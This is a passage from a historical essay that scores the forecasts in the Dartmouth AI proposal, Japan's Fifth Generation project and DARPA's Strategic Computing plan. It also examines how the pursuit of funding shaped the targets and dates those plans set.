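The joint forecast is impossible to score. It applied only if the group worked together for a summer, and most of them did not. The authors also gave no measure of a "significant advance". Solomonoff's paper, which he wrote during the meeting and which changed Minsky's research, could count as one. But a stricter judge would want a working program, and the programs shown there came from teams that had started before the meeting. Both standards are reasonable, so even a full summer of joint work might not have settled whether the forecast was right.

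Rochester made a more precise promise in his own statement. He was using a computer to test the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of how brain cells form concepts, and wrote that he would finish the work and a final report by the next summer. He and his colleagues published a paper on it in the proceedings of a September 1956 symposium, so he met his date or came very close. Minsky, who had stated only a hope, probably fell short of it. In August his geometry idea was still not concrete enough for Rochester to start on, and it was for a different machine from the one Minsky had described in the proposal.

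Machines in December 2026 use language fluently and solve problems that only people could solve in 1955. Their developers achieved this mostly by training large networks on data, without first describing each feature of intelligence. The Dartmouth proposal was right that machines could do such things, but it is still unclear whether anyone can describe intelligence as precisely as the proposal conjectured.

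### A harsher verdict

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classed the proposal as a plan, and so as a conditional forecast. The three reviewers tried to judge it as a reader in 1955 would have, and their verdict was favourable. The proposers were as expert as anyone could be, they had broken the problem into parts, and some of them had built working computers. Computers were already doing mathematics that had once required highly skilled people, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder. The full text did not strike the reviewers as overconfident.

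They nevertheless concluded that the proposal's predictions were "very wrong", because every task proved much harder than the Dartmouth group had claimed and none was complete even in 2014. They thought the group erred because it could formalize part of its informal understanding of certain concepts and assumed it could formalize the rest.

This verdict treats the list of tasks as a promise to complete them. The proposal said only that the group would attempt them and that an advance on at least one was possible. Armstrong and colleagues also thought the project would have seemed ideal if the proposers had shown more humility about which parts might be hard. But the proposal said that existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, that nobody had precisely formulated its idea about language, and that its conjecture about creativity was clearly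 incomplete. Rochester added that it was too early to predict how far he would have got by the summer.

The reviewers were probably right that the group underestimated the difficulty. It planned to spend one summer on language, creativity and self-improvement, so it must have thought these problems could be solved fairly soon. The group also believed that better programs mattered more than better machines. The IBM 701 had 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, and nobody has written a program of that size that uses English well. This is a reasonable criticism, but the group did not put a date on its belief.

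### Whether the money mattered

The length of the stated timeline is the strongest sign that funding affected it. A reader of *AI prediction case study 1*, a version of the 2014 assessment posted on a forum, compared the proposal to an industrial project estimate and suggested that, like most such estimates, it had been made to fit the deadline and the budget. McCarthy's recollection partly supports this. He had heard of a successful RAND Corporation summer study on a defence topic, and thought that several people working full time on AI for a summer "might make significant progress". The two months therefore seem to come from the format of a summer study rather than an estimate of how long any of the seven problems would take. However, the proposal's authors also fitted their ambitions to the time by forecasting only an advance.

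There is little sign that they exaggerated to win the grant. They knew from the June meeting that Morison was sceptical, which gave them a reason to sound careful as well as exciting. He had reservations about how clear the field was and how much to risk on it, so promising results by an earlier date would probably not have helped. McCarthy did choose a bold name for the summer project, but he said he did so to state its real goal. He and Shannon were editing a book of papers on related subjects, for which Shannon had insisted on a modest title, *Automata Studies*, and many of the papers that arrived seemed pedestrian to McCarthy. The name may have helped to raise support later. McCarthy recalled that when he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, they met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare".

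The timing of the grant probably affected the outcome more than its size. McCarthy said in a later interview that the foundation had not given nearly enough for everyone to stay all summer. But in 1987 he doubted that the organizers had spent even the $7,500. He said instead that the money arrived in December, when most people already had plans, and that in hindsight they should have aimed for 1957. Both accounts could be true if the grant was too small to book ten people for the summer but more than enough for the short visits that most of them made.

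Before the meeting, Minsky wrote the other organisers a letter, which is the closest thing to a private text to compare with the proposal. He bet that by the time the meeting started they would have "an unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters" and would waste little time on such trivialities. He was badly wrong, but he had no funder to impress, which suggests that his optimism was sincere. However, in the passages Grace Solomonoff quotes, he doesn't say when any machine would be built.

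Other papers could allow a closer comparison. In March 1955, five months before the proposal, Rochester read a prepared statement at an engineers' symposium. History of Information lists the statement as *The Design of Machines to Simulate the Behavior of the Human Brain*. McCarthy's own file list, in SAILDART (1989), includes 35 pages of manuscripts on the AI problem that he tentatively dated to June 1956, when he already had the grant. The *Directory of Box A*, a catalogue of Ray Solomonoff's papers, lists Minsky's *A Framework for an Artificial Intelligence*. Decades later, in the slides *Dartmouth and Beyond*, McCarthy wrote about how long human-level AI would take: "Maybe five years. Maybe 500 years." By then he had seen many forecasts fail, so his answer is weak evidence of what he expected in 1955.

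## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1981 to 1992

Japan's Fifth Generation planners set dozens of measures of success and a date for meeting them, so the results of their plans are much easier to check than those of the Dartmouth group, which set none.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted to know what kind of computer the country should develop for the 1990s. At its request JIPDEC, a non-profit computing body, set up a committee in 1979, chaired by Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, with members from universities, government laboratories and the main computer manufacturers. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) presented the committee's conclusions in English, and foreign researchers heard the plan at a conference in October 1981. The fifth generation was to differ from earlier ones in what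 it did, whereas those had differed from each other in their components, from vacuum tubes to chips holding very large numbers of circuits.

### What the committee proposed

Engineers had designed the computers of the time mainly for arithmetic, but the committee wanted machines that could draw conclusions from stored knowledge. Given the facts that Hanako is Taro's mother and Yuki is Hanako's mother, and the rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother, such a machine could conclude that Yuki is Taro's grandmother. In logic programming, people write facts and rules like these, and the machine finds the steps that lead to a conclusion. Prolog is the best-known language for this.

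Each such step is a logical inference. The committee estimated that existing computers needed 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions per inference and managed 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second. It aimed for 100 million to 1 billion a second, at least a thousandfold improvement. Much of the gain was to come from parallel processing, in which many processors work at the same time. If ten rules might answer a question, ten processors can each try one.

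The machine would have a large store of knowledge that it could search within seconds, and people would be able to use it through speech, pictures and everyday language. The committee also set targets for applications. A translation system was to handle several languages and 100,000 words with 90% accuracy, leaving people to correct the remaining 10%, and cost at most 30% as much as human translation. A "phonetic typewriter" was to take dictation with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and correct its own errors, and another speech system was to hold a natural conversation. A program for the board game Go was to reach the first amateur grade. The committee planned to complete prototypes of the whole system in 1990.

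The committee gave no accuracy figure for speech; press accounts added the 95% target. The committee also did not define its 90% accuracy figure for translation, which could refer to sentences or words. If 90% of sentences needed no correction, the system would save a translator most of the work. If 90% of words were right and the errors were independent, only about 12% of 20-word sentences would be free of mistakes. The provision for human editing fits the first reading better.

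The intermediate target for the translation system was a vocabulary of 5,000 words by the end of the middle stage, which left a twentyfold increase for the last few years. The committee knew that machine translation was difficult. It noted that people had once thought it readily achievable, and that research had declined when the task proved too hard.

Most of these figures are targets rather than forecasts, and the committee called them targets. It wrote that rigid targets were difficult to set for long-term research, and it expected to amend them along the way. It wanted them to be ambitious enough to stimulate original work, but warned against overdoing it and losing sight of economic feasibility. It also considered finding a dead end early as important as succeeding.

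The committee was less careful in the chapters on benefits to society. It wrote that people would use fifth generation computers widely in the 1990s, and that the decade would bring robots with senses and intelligence approaching those of humans. A reader could fairly take these statements as forecasts.

### The project that Japan paid for

MITI launched the project in 1982 and, together with the manufacturers, founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry it out. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had chaired the committee's group on basic theory, became its research director.

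Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduced Koichi Furukawa's account of the project's goals. Furukawa had been involved since the planning stage. ICOT was to develop hardware and software techniques and a 1,000-processor prototype that would run at 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second. The schedule allowed three years for basic techniques, four for parts of the system and three for the complete prototype. The speed target is the same as in 1981, but Furukawa's list of goals omits translation, speech and Go.

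It is hard to say exactly when the project dropped these targets. Furukawa wrote after the research had ended, when insiders had a reason to remember the goals they had met. But the narrower description was public by 1987, when Fuchi's *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* presented the project as a source of basic techniques for future translation systems. ICOT also had regular opportunities to change course. According to *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, it planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and its budget depended on what it had achieved.

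If MITI knowingly paid for the narrower project, ICOT was not obliged to deliver a translation machine to the ministry. Foreign readers, however, had learned about the project from the wider plan.

They also overestimated the project's funding. In 1983 Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* reported a $450 million commitment from the Japanese government, about ¥107 billion at that year's average exchange rate. But MITI had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. According to Furukawa, ICOT received about ¥8 billion for the first stage, ¥22 billion for the second and ¥21 billion for 1989 to 1991. An eleventh year, added for evaluation and improvements, cost ¥3.6 billion. The total of about ¥54 billion was half the amount Time had reported.

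This difference is hard to see in dollars because the yen rose so much in the meantime. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the investment as ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the dollar figure looks close to the one announced ten years earlier. A smaller budget might help explain why ICOT attempted less, but the 1981 targets can still be scored because the committee had not made them conditional on any particular sum.

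ICOT began with Prolog and built a workstation for an extended version of it. But Prolog could not express several things happening at once, which Furukawa called a serious problem. A Prolog program tries one rule and, if that fails, goes back to try another. Kazunori Ueda designed a new language, GHC, in which a program commits to one suitable rule and does not return to the alternatives. This made programs easier to divide among processors, and ICOT based its parallel machines and their operating system on GHC.

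Progress looked poor when the Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted a critic who called 64 processors "quite a step down" from the 1,000 first announced. But by June 1992, ICOT had prototypes that used up to 1,000 processors.

### Scoring the targets

| Claim | Due | In the funded plan? | Result for the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, 1981 plan | 1990 | Yes, with a later date | Met late, by up to a year and a half |
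| The same speed with 1,000 processors, funded plan | March 1992 | Yes | Met on time, probably near the bottom of the range |
| Translation with 100,000 words, 90% accurate, at 30% of the human cost | 1990 | No | Not met |
| Dictation and conversation with 10,000 words | 1990 | No | Not met |
| Go at the first amateur grade | 1990 | No | Not met |
| Fifth generation computers in wide use | End of 1999 | No | Not met |

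The marks for speed are based partly on a calculation. Furukawa expected a single circuit board in the year 2000 to perform about 20 million inferences a second, 100 times as many as a board in ICOT's parallel machine. That implies 200,000 a second for each of ICOT's boards, which held one processor. A thousand of them would perform fewer than 200 million because they would lose some time coordinating their work. Furukawa did not expect a large machine to reach 1 billion until around 2000. JIPDEC's research director was also a little guarded, writing that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent" by March 1992.

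Others have since reached the targets that ICOT abandoned. As of December 2026, AI systems translate, take dictation and converse. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, so the Go target was met at most 26 years late. These successes, which came mainly from machine learning rather than logic programming, do not count in the project's favor.

Whether the project succeeded depends heavily on which document one judges it against. ICOT kept the main promise in its funded plan, but the project missed most of the 1981 targets for what people could do with the machines.

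### The evaluations of 1992

ICOT asked foreign researchers to assess the project at a workshop in June 1992, but they were unlikely to be harsh. According to the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the organizers expected to hear from leading scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project, and wanted to thank them for their support. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged the project an outstanding success. He disclosed that he had shared Fuchi's vision of logic since 1979 and had lectured at the 1981 conference.

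Ehud Shapiro also had a stake in the outcome, because ICOT had studied his language, Concurrent Prolog, before designing its own. Even so, his verdict was mixed. Shapiro (1992) concluded that ICOT had reached its technological goals and that its applications were enough to show logic programming was practical. But he and other supporters had hoped that within ten years logic programming would be proven superior beyond doubt and commercial products would be well under way, and neither had happened. He thought the schedule had left too little time for applications and, more importantly, that people who needed the applications should have developed them, rather than ICOT in an artificial setting.

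ICOT's target, set in inferences per second, contributed to this result. It measured how fast a machine carried out one particular method, but not whether that method solved problems better or more cheaply than an ordinary computer would. ICOT could therefore meet its target in full without giving manufacturers a reason to adopt its machines.

Gallaire was more critical in *Report on FGCS Project*. He had never believed that researchers could achieve very significant parts of the grand plan, but he had expected some of the technology to be in use by the end, and found little. Bibel accepted that the economic impact was probably close to zero, but thought this an unfair test of basic research. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the project a major success while acknowledging the criticism that some of its estimates for speech were over-ambitious.

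Another assessment, *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, blamed the way MITI had organized the research. It argued that nobody can plan ten years of basic research, and that the fixed phases, milestones and hardware suited an industrial development project better. ICOT could revise its detailed plans between stages, but it still had to produce a large parallel machine at the end.

The evaluations were also partly requests for more money. Shapiro compared the workshop to "psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended, because one speaker after another praised the project and urged them to extend ICOT's life. Speakers warned that the results would otherwise be lost. Shapiro agreed that the software would not survive without support, and proposed about 50 research grants of ¥10 million a year each for groups willing to use it. Such warnings warrant the same caution as claims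 in any funding proposal.

ICOT's software ran only on its own special machines, and most speakers thought this had reduced its influence. MITI paid for a two-year follow-on project to move the software to ordinary computers.

MITI was also starting a new programme, Real World Computing. Treleaven had read its planning documents and wrote that replacing logic with neural networks throughout the Fifth Generation plan would make the two almost identical. He meant this as praise for the old plan, but it also shows how easily planners can reuse a successful case for funding when the favoured technology changes.

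### Fuchi's defence

The public verdict was harsher than the workshop's. A New York Times story of 5 June 1992, quoted at length in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project was "fizzling to a close" after missing many of its ambitious goals. Fuchi had replied to such criticism in his speech at that week's conference, saying that critics had called the project too reckless ten years earlier and now complained that it had failed to achieve such grand goals. He argued that it seemed to have fallen short because outsiders had exaggerated its aims at the start.

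Bibel supported him, writing that the public had mistaken a vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. Cultural differences may have added to the confusion. According to *The Next Generation Computer*, Tokyo College's summary of a historian's talk, American visitors did not find the goals of American AI research in ICOT's work, and many histories written from their perspective treat the project as a puzzling failure.

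The 100,000-word translation system, however, came from the planners' own committee, which included Fuchi and listed the system in a table of targets. The committee also wrote that the project would ultimately lead to knowledge processing of a standard "comparable to human brain", although it set no date. It foresaw the danger of misconceptions abroad and recommended public relations work to prevent them. Fuchi was right that ICOT had taken on a much narrower task than the one the newspapers described, but the planners had supplied much of the material for the exaggeration.

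### A rival's plan as a funding argument

In 1983 the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, a book about Japan's "computer challenge to the world". They predicted that the Japanese would largely succeed, and argued that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it made a similar effort. The message spread well beyond specialists to owners of home computers, who read in the magazine COMPUTE! (1983) that fifth generation machines would work at a level far beyond anything then familiar. Feigenbaum was a leading expert on the subject but not a neutral one, since he had pioneered expert systems and helped found companies that sold them.

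American computer manufacturers responded to the Japanese project in 1982 by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that settled in Austin, Texas. Its members were competitors who would normally have kept their research separate, but competition from Japan gave them a reason to pool their money. The Defense Department's Strategic Computing programme was also partly a response to Japan.

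Britain cut its support for AI in the 1970s after the Lighthill report. In 1983, after British officials and researchers had seen the Japanese plan, the government launched the Alvey programme, which was to spend about £350 million on advanced computing over five years. The government provided £200 million and industry the rest. Treleaven thought the Japanese project's main effect abroad was on how governments organized research. He wrote that before the project, European companies and universities had very little contact, even within the same country.

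Much of the alarm was probably sincere. Japanese companies had done well in electronics and manufacturing. American computer companies still had a far larger share of the world market, but partly because customers depended on existing software. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Japanese Threat*, a 1983 analysis by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment raised the possibility that a new kind of computer could make this advantage less important. Such a computer would not have needed to think like a person to threaten American companies.

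The project drew a large reaction for its size. Its annual spending was less than 1% of the electronics and communications equipment industry's research budget, according to the encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer*.

The 1992 New York Times story contains more direct evidence of exaggeration. Some American computer scientists told the newspaper privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the scope and threat of the Japanese project to win more government support for computer science. They were speaking anonymously about other people, ten years later, so their account cannot show how common the practice was or whether the colleagues believed what they said. But the scientists had little to gain from saying this.

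Exaggerating a rival's prospects is also safer than exaggerating one's own. A team that promises a translation machine by 1990 may have to explain in 1991 why it has none, but a researcher who warns that Japan will have one by 1990 has promised nothing. If the Japanese fail, the money for the response has already been spent, so the researcher's penalty for being wrong, in the model of strategic misstatement, is close to zero. A funder can ask applicants what their own team will deliver, but usually has no way to question the rival.

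American and British researchers gained most clearly from the alarm, which helped bring them new programmes. Feigenbaum and McCorduck gained readers, and companies selling expert systems could give customers a reason to hurry. ICOT may have benefited too. MITI continued to favour the project in its early years, even though the ministry's overall budget for high technology had fallen by 20% in three years. Foreign fear was a sign that the plan mattered. By 1992 the publicity had become a burden for ICOT, whose director had to explain why it had not built machines that it was never funded to build.

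## DARPA's Strategic Computing plan, 1983 to 1993

Two years after Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, the American defence research agency DARPA issued its own ten-year plan for intelligent machines. *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million and described three military systems that the research would make possible.

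An autonomous land vehicle would drive itself up to 50 km across country, at up to 60 km/h, scout an area and report what it found. A "pilot's associate" would handle routine chores in a fighter cockpit, watch for faults and advise on tactics. A battle management system would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group by estimating what the enemy probably intended, proposing responses, simulating their outcomes and drafting the orders for the one the commander chose.

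DARPA expected these applications to "pull" the underlying technology forward. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h has little time to recognise a road, so it needs better vision programs, which need faster computers, which need better chips. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision would take 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 could execute 30 to 40 million. The new computers also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt. At the time, a university robot that steered itself along a corridor needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre.

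The plan's charts covered 1984 to 1993 and assigned each step to a fiscal year, ending on 30 September. For example, computers were to recognise simple terrain by 1986 and carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1992. DARPA called these steps objectives, which suggests they were targets, and warned that the charts were not a closed schedule. But it also wrote "we believe that the goals are achievable", so a member of Congress could fairly read them as forecasts too.

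### Heilmeier's questions

By 1983, DARPA's researchers had been under pressure to promise practical results for more than a decade. *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, traces this pressure to the Vietnam War. In 1970 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct military use. It repealed the rule a year later, but the department kept following it. Larry Roberts, who managed computing research at DARPA, recalled that the agency's submissions to Congress about AI were "written so that the possible impact was emphasized" rather than the theory.

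George Heilmeier made the demand more specific when he became DARPA's director in 1975. Roland and Shiman give an early version of his Catechism, with six questions instead of today's eight. Anyone who wanted his signature had to describe the state of the technology, the limits of existing methods and what the proposal added. They also had to say how to measure success, which milestones and interim tests they would face, and how he could tell they were making progress.

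Heilmeier recalled a delegation of AI researchers telling him that his job was to give money to good people and ask no questions. He refused. The share of the computing office's money that went to basic research fell from about 60% before his time to 42% by 1980. He also drastically cut funding for speech recognition after its researchers missed their benchmarks.

None of the six questions is about the team's chance of success, so an applicant with one chance in three and an applicant with nine in ten could give identical answers. A researcher who does not know when a result will come would also find it hard to answer the questions honestly.

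### Kahn and Cooper

Robert Kahn became head of DARPA's computing office in 1979. He had helped design the protocols that connect the internet, and had done well under Heilmeier because his networks already worked. He thought that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances, and that military uses would follow from general progress, but he would not say which uses, or when. He compared research to the Lewis and Clark expedition, whose leaders could not have described the American West before crossing it.

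Kahn's first draft, from September 1982, reflected this view. He asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years and justified the sum by citing competition with Japan. He listed sixteen general abilities, such as understanding speech and interpreting images, and sorted them by how soon work on each should begin. He expected only one or two specific applications to make much progress within the six years.

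Robert Cooper, DARPA's director since 1981, had run NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. He liked Kahn's idea and tried it out on influential members of Congress and their aides. They were friendly, but advised him that so large a sum needed a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Cooper concluded that he had to name the machines the money would produce, give each a target date, and set milestones along the way.

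Roland and Shiman describe how the dates were then added to the plan in stages. In May 1983 Kahn produced a draft with three applications and many numerical goals. He set dates for most of the goals for computer speed, but not for those for speech or for recognising military equipment. A July version contained an admission that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which are hard to schedule.

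In September, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper asked Lynn Conway to rewrite the plan. Conway, an expert on chip design, had joined DARPA the month before. Her team narrowed the focus and strengthened the military case. Kahn found the result "inflammatory", but Cooper thought it lacked only time lines and milestones. Cooper pressed Kahn to add them, and Kahn did so on condition that the plan carried no author's name.

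To get the dates, Kahn asked specialists where their fields might be in five or ten years with appropriate funding. He told them to be ambitious but realistic. Most belonged to the community that DARPA already supported, so they were forecasting the results of money they or their colleagues hoped to receive. President Reagan signed the law that funded the programme on 8 December 1983.

Clinton Kelly, who helped Cooper define the applications, and his colleague Ronald Ohlander asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable for the vehicle. Kelly found their estimates too cautious and, as he remembered it, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers protested, and the two sides settled on a schedule that Kelly thought was too easy and the researchers still thought was too hard.

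### What the dispute reveals about the dates

There is unusually direct evidence that the Strategic Computing plan included dates because it needed funding. Successive drafts survive, and historians could interview the participants about who had wanted each change. The man who conceived the programme thought nobody could predict when it would produce military results, but he supplied dates because his director believed Congress would not fund it without them.

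The evidence that funding made the dates too early is weaker. Kahn objected to naming any dates, which doesn't mean he privately expected later ones. The vehicle's schedule comes closer to strategic misstatement, because DARPA adopted dates that the researchers thought were too early. But Kelly's stated reason was that pressure would make the researchers deliver more. On his account, the schedule was a demanding target rather than a way to impress Congress.

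Cooper, DARPA's director, may also have misjudged what Congress required. In April 1983, six months before the final plan, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. Roland and Shiman think that fear of Japan did most to win support for the programme in Congress. Cooper may therefore have included the dates because he thought legislators wanted them, and the programme might have got its money without them.

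The participants were recalling events from about ten years earlier, and Roland became a good friend of Kelly's through the project, but the historians had many internal documents to compare with the interviews. DARPA commissioned the book and later withdrew its support, after a new office director decided that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that critics would use an unfavourable one against the agency.

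### Scoring the vehicle

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract for the vehicle in August 1984. It built an eight-wheeled machine with a video camera, a laser scanner and a shelter full of computers. The planned and actual speeds below come from the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

| Goal | Due | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
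| 10 km/h on roads | 1985 | 3 km/h in 1985, 10 km/h in 1986 | Met late, by about a year |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles on roads | 1986 | Done in 1987 | Met late, by about a year |
| 80 km/h on roads | 1990 | Top speed of 20 km/h, in 1987 | Not met |
| 5 km/h off roads | 1987 | 3.5 to 5 km/h, in trials from August 1987 | Met on time, at the top of the range |
| 10 km/h off roads | 1989 | No faster than 5 km/h | Not met |

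The plan phrased each speed goal as "up to" a figure, so a vehicle travelling at 3 km/h would literally have met the first one. But a funder would reasonably have expected the vehicle to reach the stated figure.

The results came late but were still a great advance. Around 1980, a robot cart at Stanford University needed about ten minutes to move one metre, and outdoors it lost its way after about 15 metres. The DARPA vehicle followed a road for one kilometre in 1985 and four kilometres in 1986. By the end of the vehicle programme in 1989, the computers in such machines ran about 100 million instructions a second, between a hundredth and a thousandth of what DARPA had estimated they would need.

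The vehicle missed its goal of 80 km/h, but Dean Pomerleau developed a different approach to steering at Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers contributed much of the vehicle's software. His system, ALVINN, was a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting many numerical connections during training. Earlier road-following programs used rules to tell road from background, which engineers had to tune by hand for each road and each kind of light. ALVINN learned from examples of a person driving both how to steer and which features of the scene mattered.

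ALVINN passed 80 km/h in 1991. In its history, the National Research Council writes that ALVINN raised road speeds from 20 km/h "in 1998". That date must be a misprint, because the Council dates the 20 km/h run to 1987 in the same history.

Counting ALVINN as meeting the plan's goal one year late would be generous, because it came too late for Martin Marietta's vehicle and its method was outside the plan, which relied on stored knowledge and rules for interpreting a scene. The episode partly supports both sides of the argument at DARPA. Cooper was nearly right about when a vehicle would reach the planned speed, but Kahn had reason to doubt that anyone could foresee how researchers would achieve it.

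Speed was also an incomplete measure. By 1989 a group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had driven a computer-controlled vehicle at 100 km/h on the autobahn. Its program took advantage of the motorway's regular shape and did not look for obstacles. Shadows, puddles and dirt could confuse it. A team could therefore have beaten DARPA's road-speed goal with a machine that was useless for scouting a battlefield.

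The same problem affects the goal that the DARPA vehicle did meet. In the off-road trials it could reliably detect only obstacles at least two or three feet high, so the team chose routes without smaller ones. On these routes it completed about three-quarters of its runs. Its speed of 5 km/h looks respectable beside the 10 km/h of a person driving a pickup truck on the same course, but the person could also have handled a route that nobody had checked beforehand. The National Research Council warns that such speeds come from controlled conditions and do not reflect what the vehicle could have done on unknown ground.

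The results also suggest that Kelly's adjustment explains only part of the shortfall. If the 80 km/h target included his full twenty percent increase, the researchers' own figure would have been about 67 km/h, but the vehicle never went faster than 20. Some of the gap may reflect changed priorities, since the team turned mainly to cross-country driving in 1987. But the researchers who complained that the schedule was too hard had probably been much too optimistic themselves.

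### The other two applications

DARPA planned to judge the pilot's associate by comparing pilots' combat performance with and without it on instrumented flight ranges. The later instructions to contractors were much looser, and an Air Force scientist called them "almost philosophical".

Two teams began work in 1986. According to the Good Science Project's account of all three applications, Lockheed received $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million, and each company agreed to pay half the development costs. These contributions are weaker evidence than usual that the companies believed in the forecast, because both also hoped for an advantage in bidding for a new fighter aircraft, which was worth far more.

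In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot how to evade an attack. The computing for a 30-minute flight took 180 minutes, six times too long for practical use. The team did not regard this as a delay, because it was not yet using the fastest machines and expected better ones by about 1990.

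The Air Force was pleased enough to ask for a system that could fly on missions within three years. The project also passed the second of its two main demonstrations, in November 1989, but by about 1991 it was clear that it would not be finished, and the associate never entered service.

The plan's main promise about battle management cannot be scored as worded, because the plan set no standard for how good the system's advice had to be. It specified about 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second, which describe the system's size and speed rather than the quality of its advice. The programs did get a more realistic trial than a prepared course, because the developers did not choose the data. They set up a test room at Pearl Harbor, near the headquarters of the Pacific Fleet, and supplied it with the same data that the headquarters received. Experienced officers tried the programs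 there and suggested changes.

### Speech, vision and computing speed

DARPA did best in speech recognition, the field that it had abandoned in 1976. The plan called for a system by 1988 that could adapt to a speaker and then recognise sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary. Carnegie Mellon had one by 1987 that worked in real time with more than 90% accuracy. The final goal, due in 1992, was a system that could handle a 10,000-word vocabulary, natural grammar and any speaker, in moderate noise. Roland and Shiman report that such systems were running by the end of the programme in 1993, so DARPA met this goal on time or about a year late.

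They also judge that programs for understanding written English exceeded their milestones. Readers have to take this judgment more on trust, because some of the milestones were vague, such as the 1993 goal of "substantive understanding" of streams of text.

Speech researchers used statistics to estimate which sounds a speaker had made and which words were likely to follow one another, a method that improved with more data and faster computers. Vision researchers had no equivalent method, and extra computing power helped them much less. When DARPA revised its plans in 1987, it dropped the unmet goal of reconnaissance in changing surroundings.

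DARPA lowered some of its claims in the 1987 revision, halfway through the programme, when it still needed funding. This is a small piece of evidence that teams don't always defend an old promise when they need more money.

Expert systems, which apply a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules, also fell short. The plan called for systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 rules a second and run at up to five times the speed of real events. DARPA paid two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general tools that others could use to make such systems. Neither company produced a tool that combined all the promised abilities. By 1987 Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work at Teknowledge, was describing the programme's aim as 10,000 rules or more.

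That year Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office and told both companies to expect no further support after their current contracts. He believed that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for particular tasks and had no general principle behind them. His decision makes the outcome a weaker test of the forecast. But the work was already in trouble, and in 1993 even Hayes-Roth, who had built his career on the existing technology, wrote that it had "no hope" of producing robust and general human-like intelligence.

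DARPA aimed to build a computer for signal processing, such as analysing radar data, that could perform a trillion operations a second "by the end of a decade". This could mean 1990, the date in Kahn's May draft, or 1993. In December 1996, ASCI Red, built by Intel for an American nuclear weapons laboratory, became the first general-purpose computer to perform a trillion arithmetic operations a second on ordinary decimal numbers. DARPA therefore probably missed the goal whichever date it meant, though the field reached that speed only three to six years late.

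### Weighing the verdicts

Roland and Shiman call the programme's record in AI mixed. They found that work on speech and language succeeded, work on vision disappointed, and the general expert system that was supposed to be central to the new machines failed.

The Good Science Project is more favourable. It says that computing advanced about as fast as the planners had expected, and that lessons from the pilot's associate were useful in later systems. It also counts the applications as a success in winning DARPA a larger budget. One participant at a 1985 conference judged the whole program by its funding: "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." Much of the Good Science Project's account relies on Roland and Shiman's research, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

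The National Research Council treats the land vehicle as the next major advance in outdoor robots, a fair description when the vehicle is compared with the machines of 1980. Such progress is consistent with a poor forecasting record, because a programme can improve a technology a thousandfold and still miss its dates if its planners promised more.

In 1984 a Defense Department advisory panel endorsed the plan's applications, but two members dissented. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, thought the plan overemphasised "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". Robert Everett, who had helped create the American air defence system SAGE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA had suggested, so the plan's later failure to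 meet its goals was at least partly foreseeable.

Budget cuts are a partial excuse, since a law to reduce the federal deficit disrupted the programme after 1985. But DARPA had not made its milestones conditional on a particular sum, and it had written that later budgets would depend on progress.

The plan's dates were more accurate for near goals than for distant ones. Among the goals due by 1988, the vehicle was on time or about a year late, and the 1,000-word speech system was early. Most of the measurable goals due after 1988 were missed, with the 10,000-word speech system as the main exception. This pattern would be expected if researchers could judge the next step fairly well but had to guess at the rest.

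It also fits the incentives. Cooper, the director, had decided on arrival to stay exactly four years, and he left in July 1985. Kahn, the office head, left two months later. Almost every deadline in the plan fell after both men had gone, so neither would have to ask Congress for more money after missing one.

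## Reviews ordered by funders: the ALPAC and Lighthill reports

People who promise results by a distant date have often left by then, but their funder can still order a review. Reviewers can ask for results and costs that outsiders never see and compare them with the promises. But the funder chooses the reviewers and sets their question, usually while deciding whether to keep paying, and the reviewers may want the money to go to other research. Two negative reviews, the American ALPAC report on machine translation (1966) and the British Lighthill report on AI (1973), became famous because funding fell after both.

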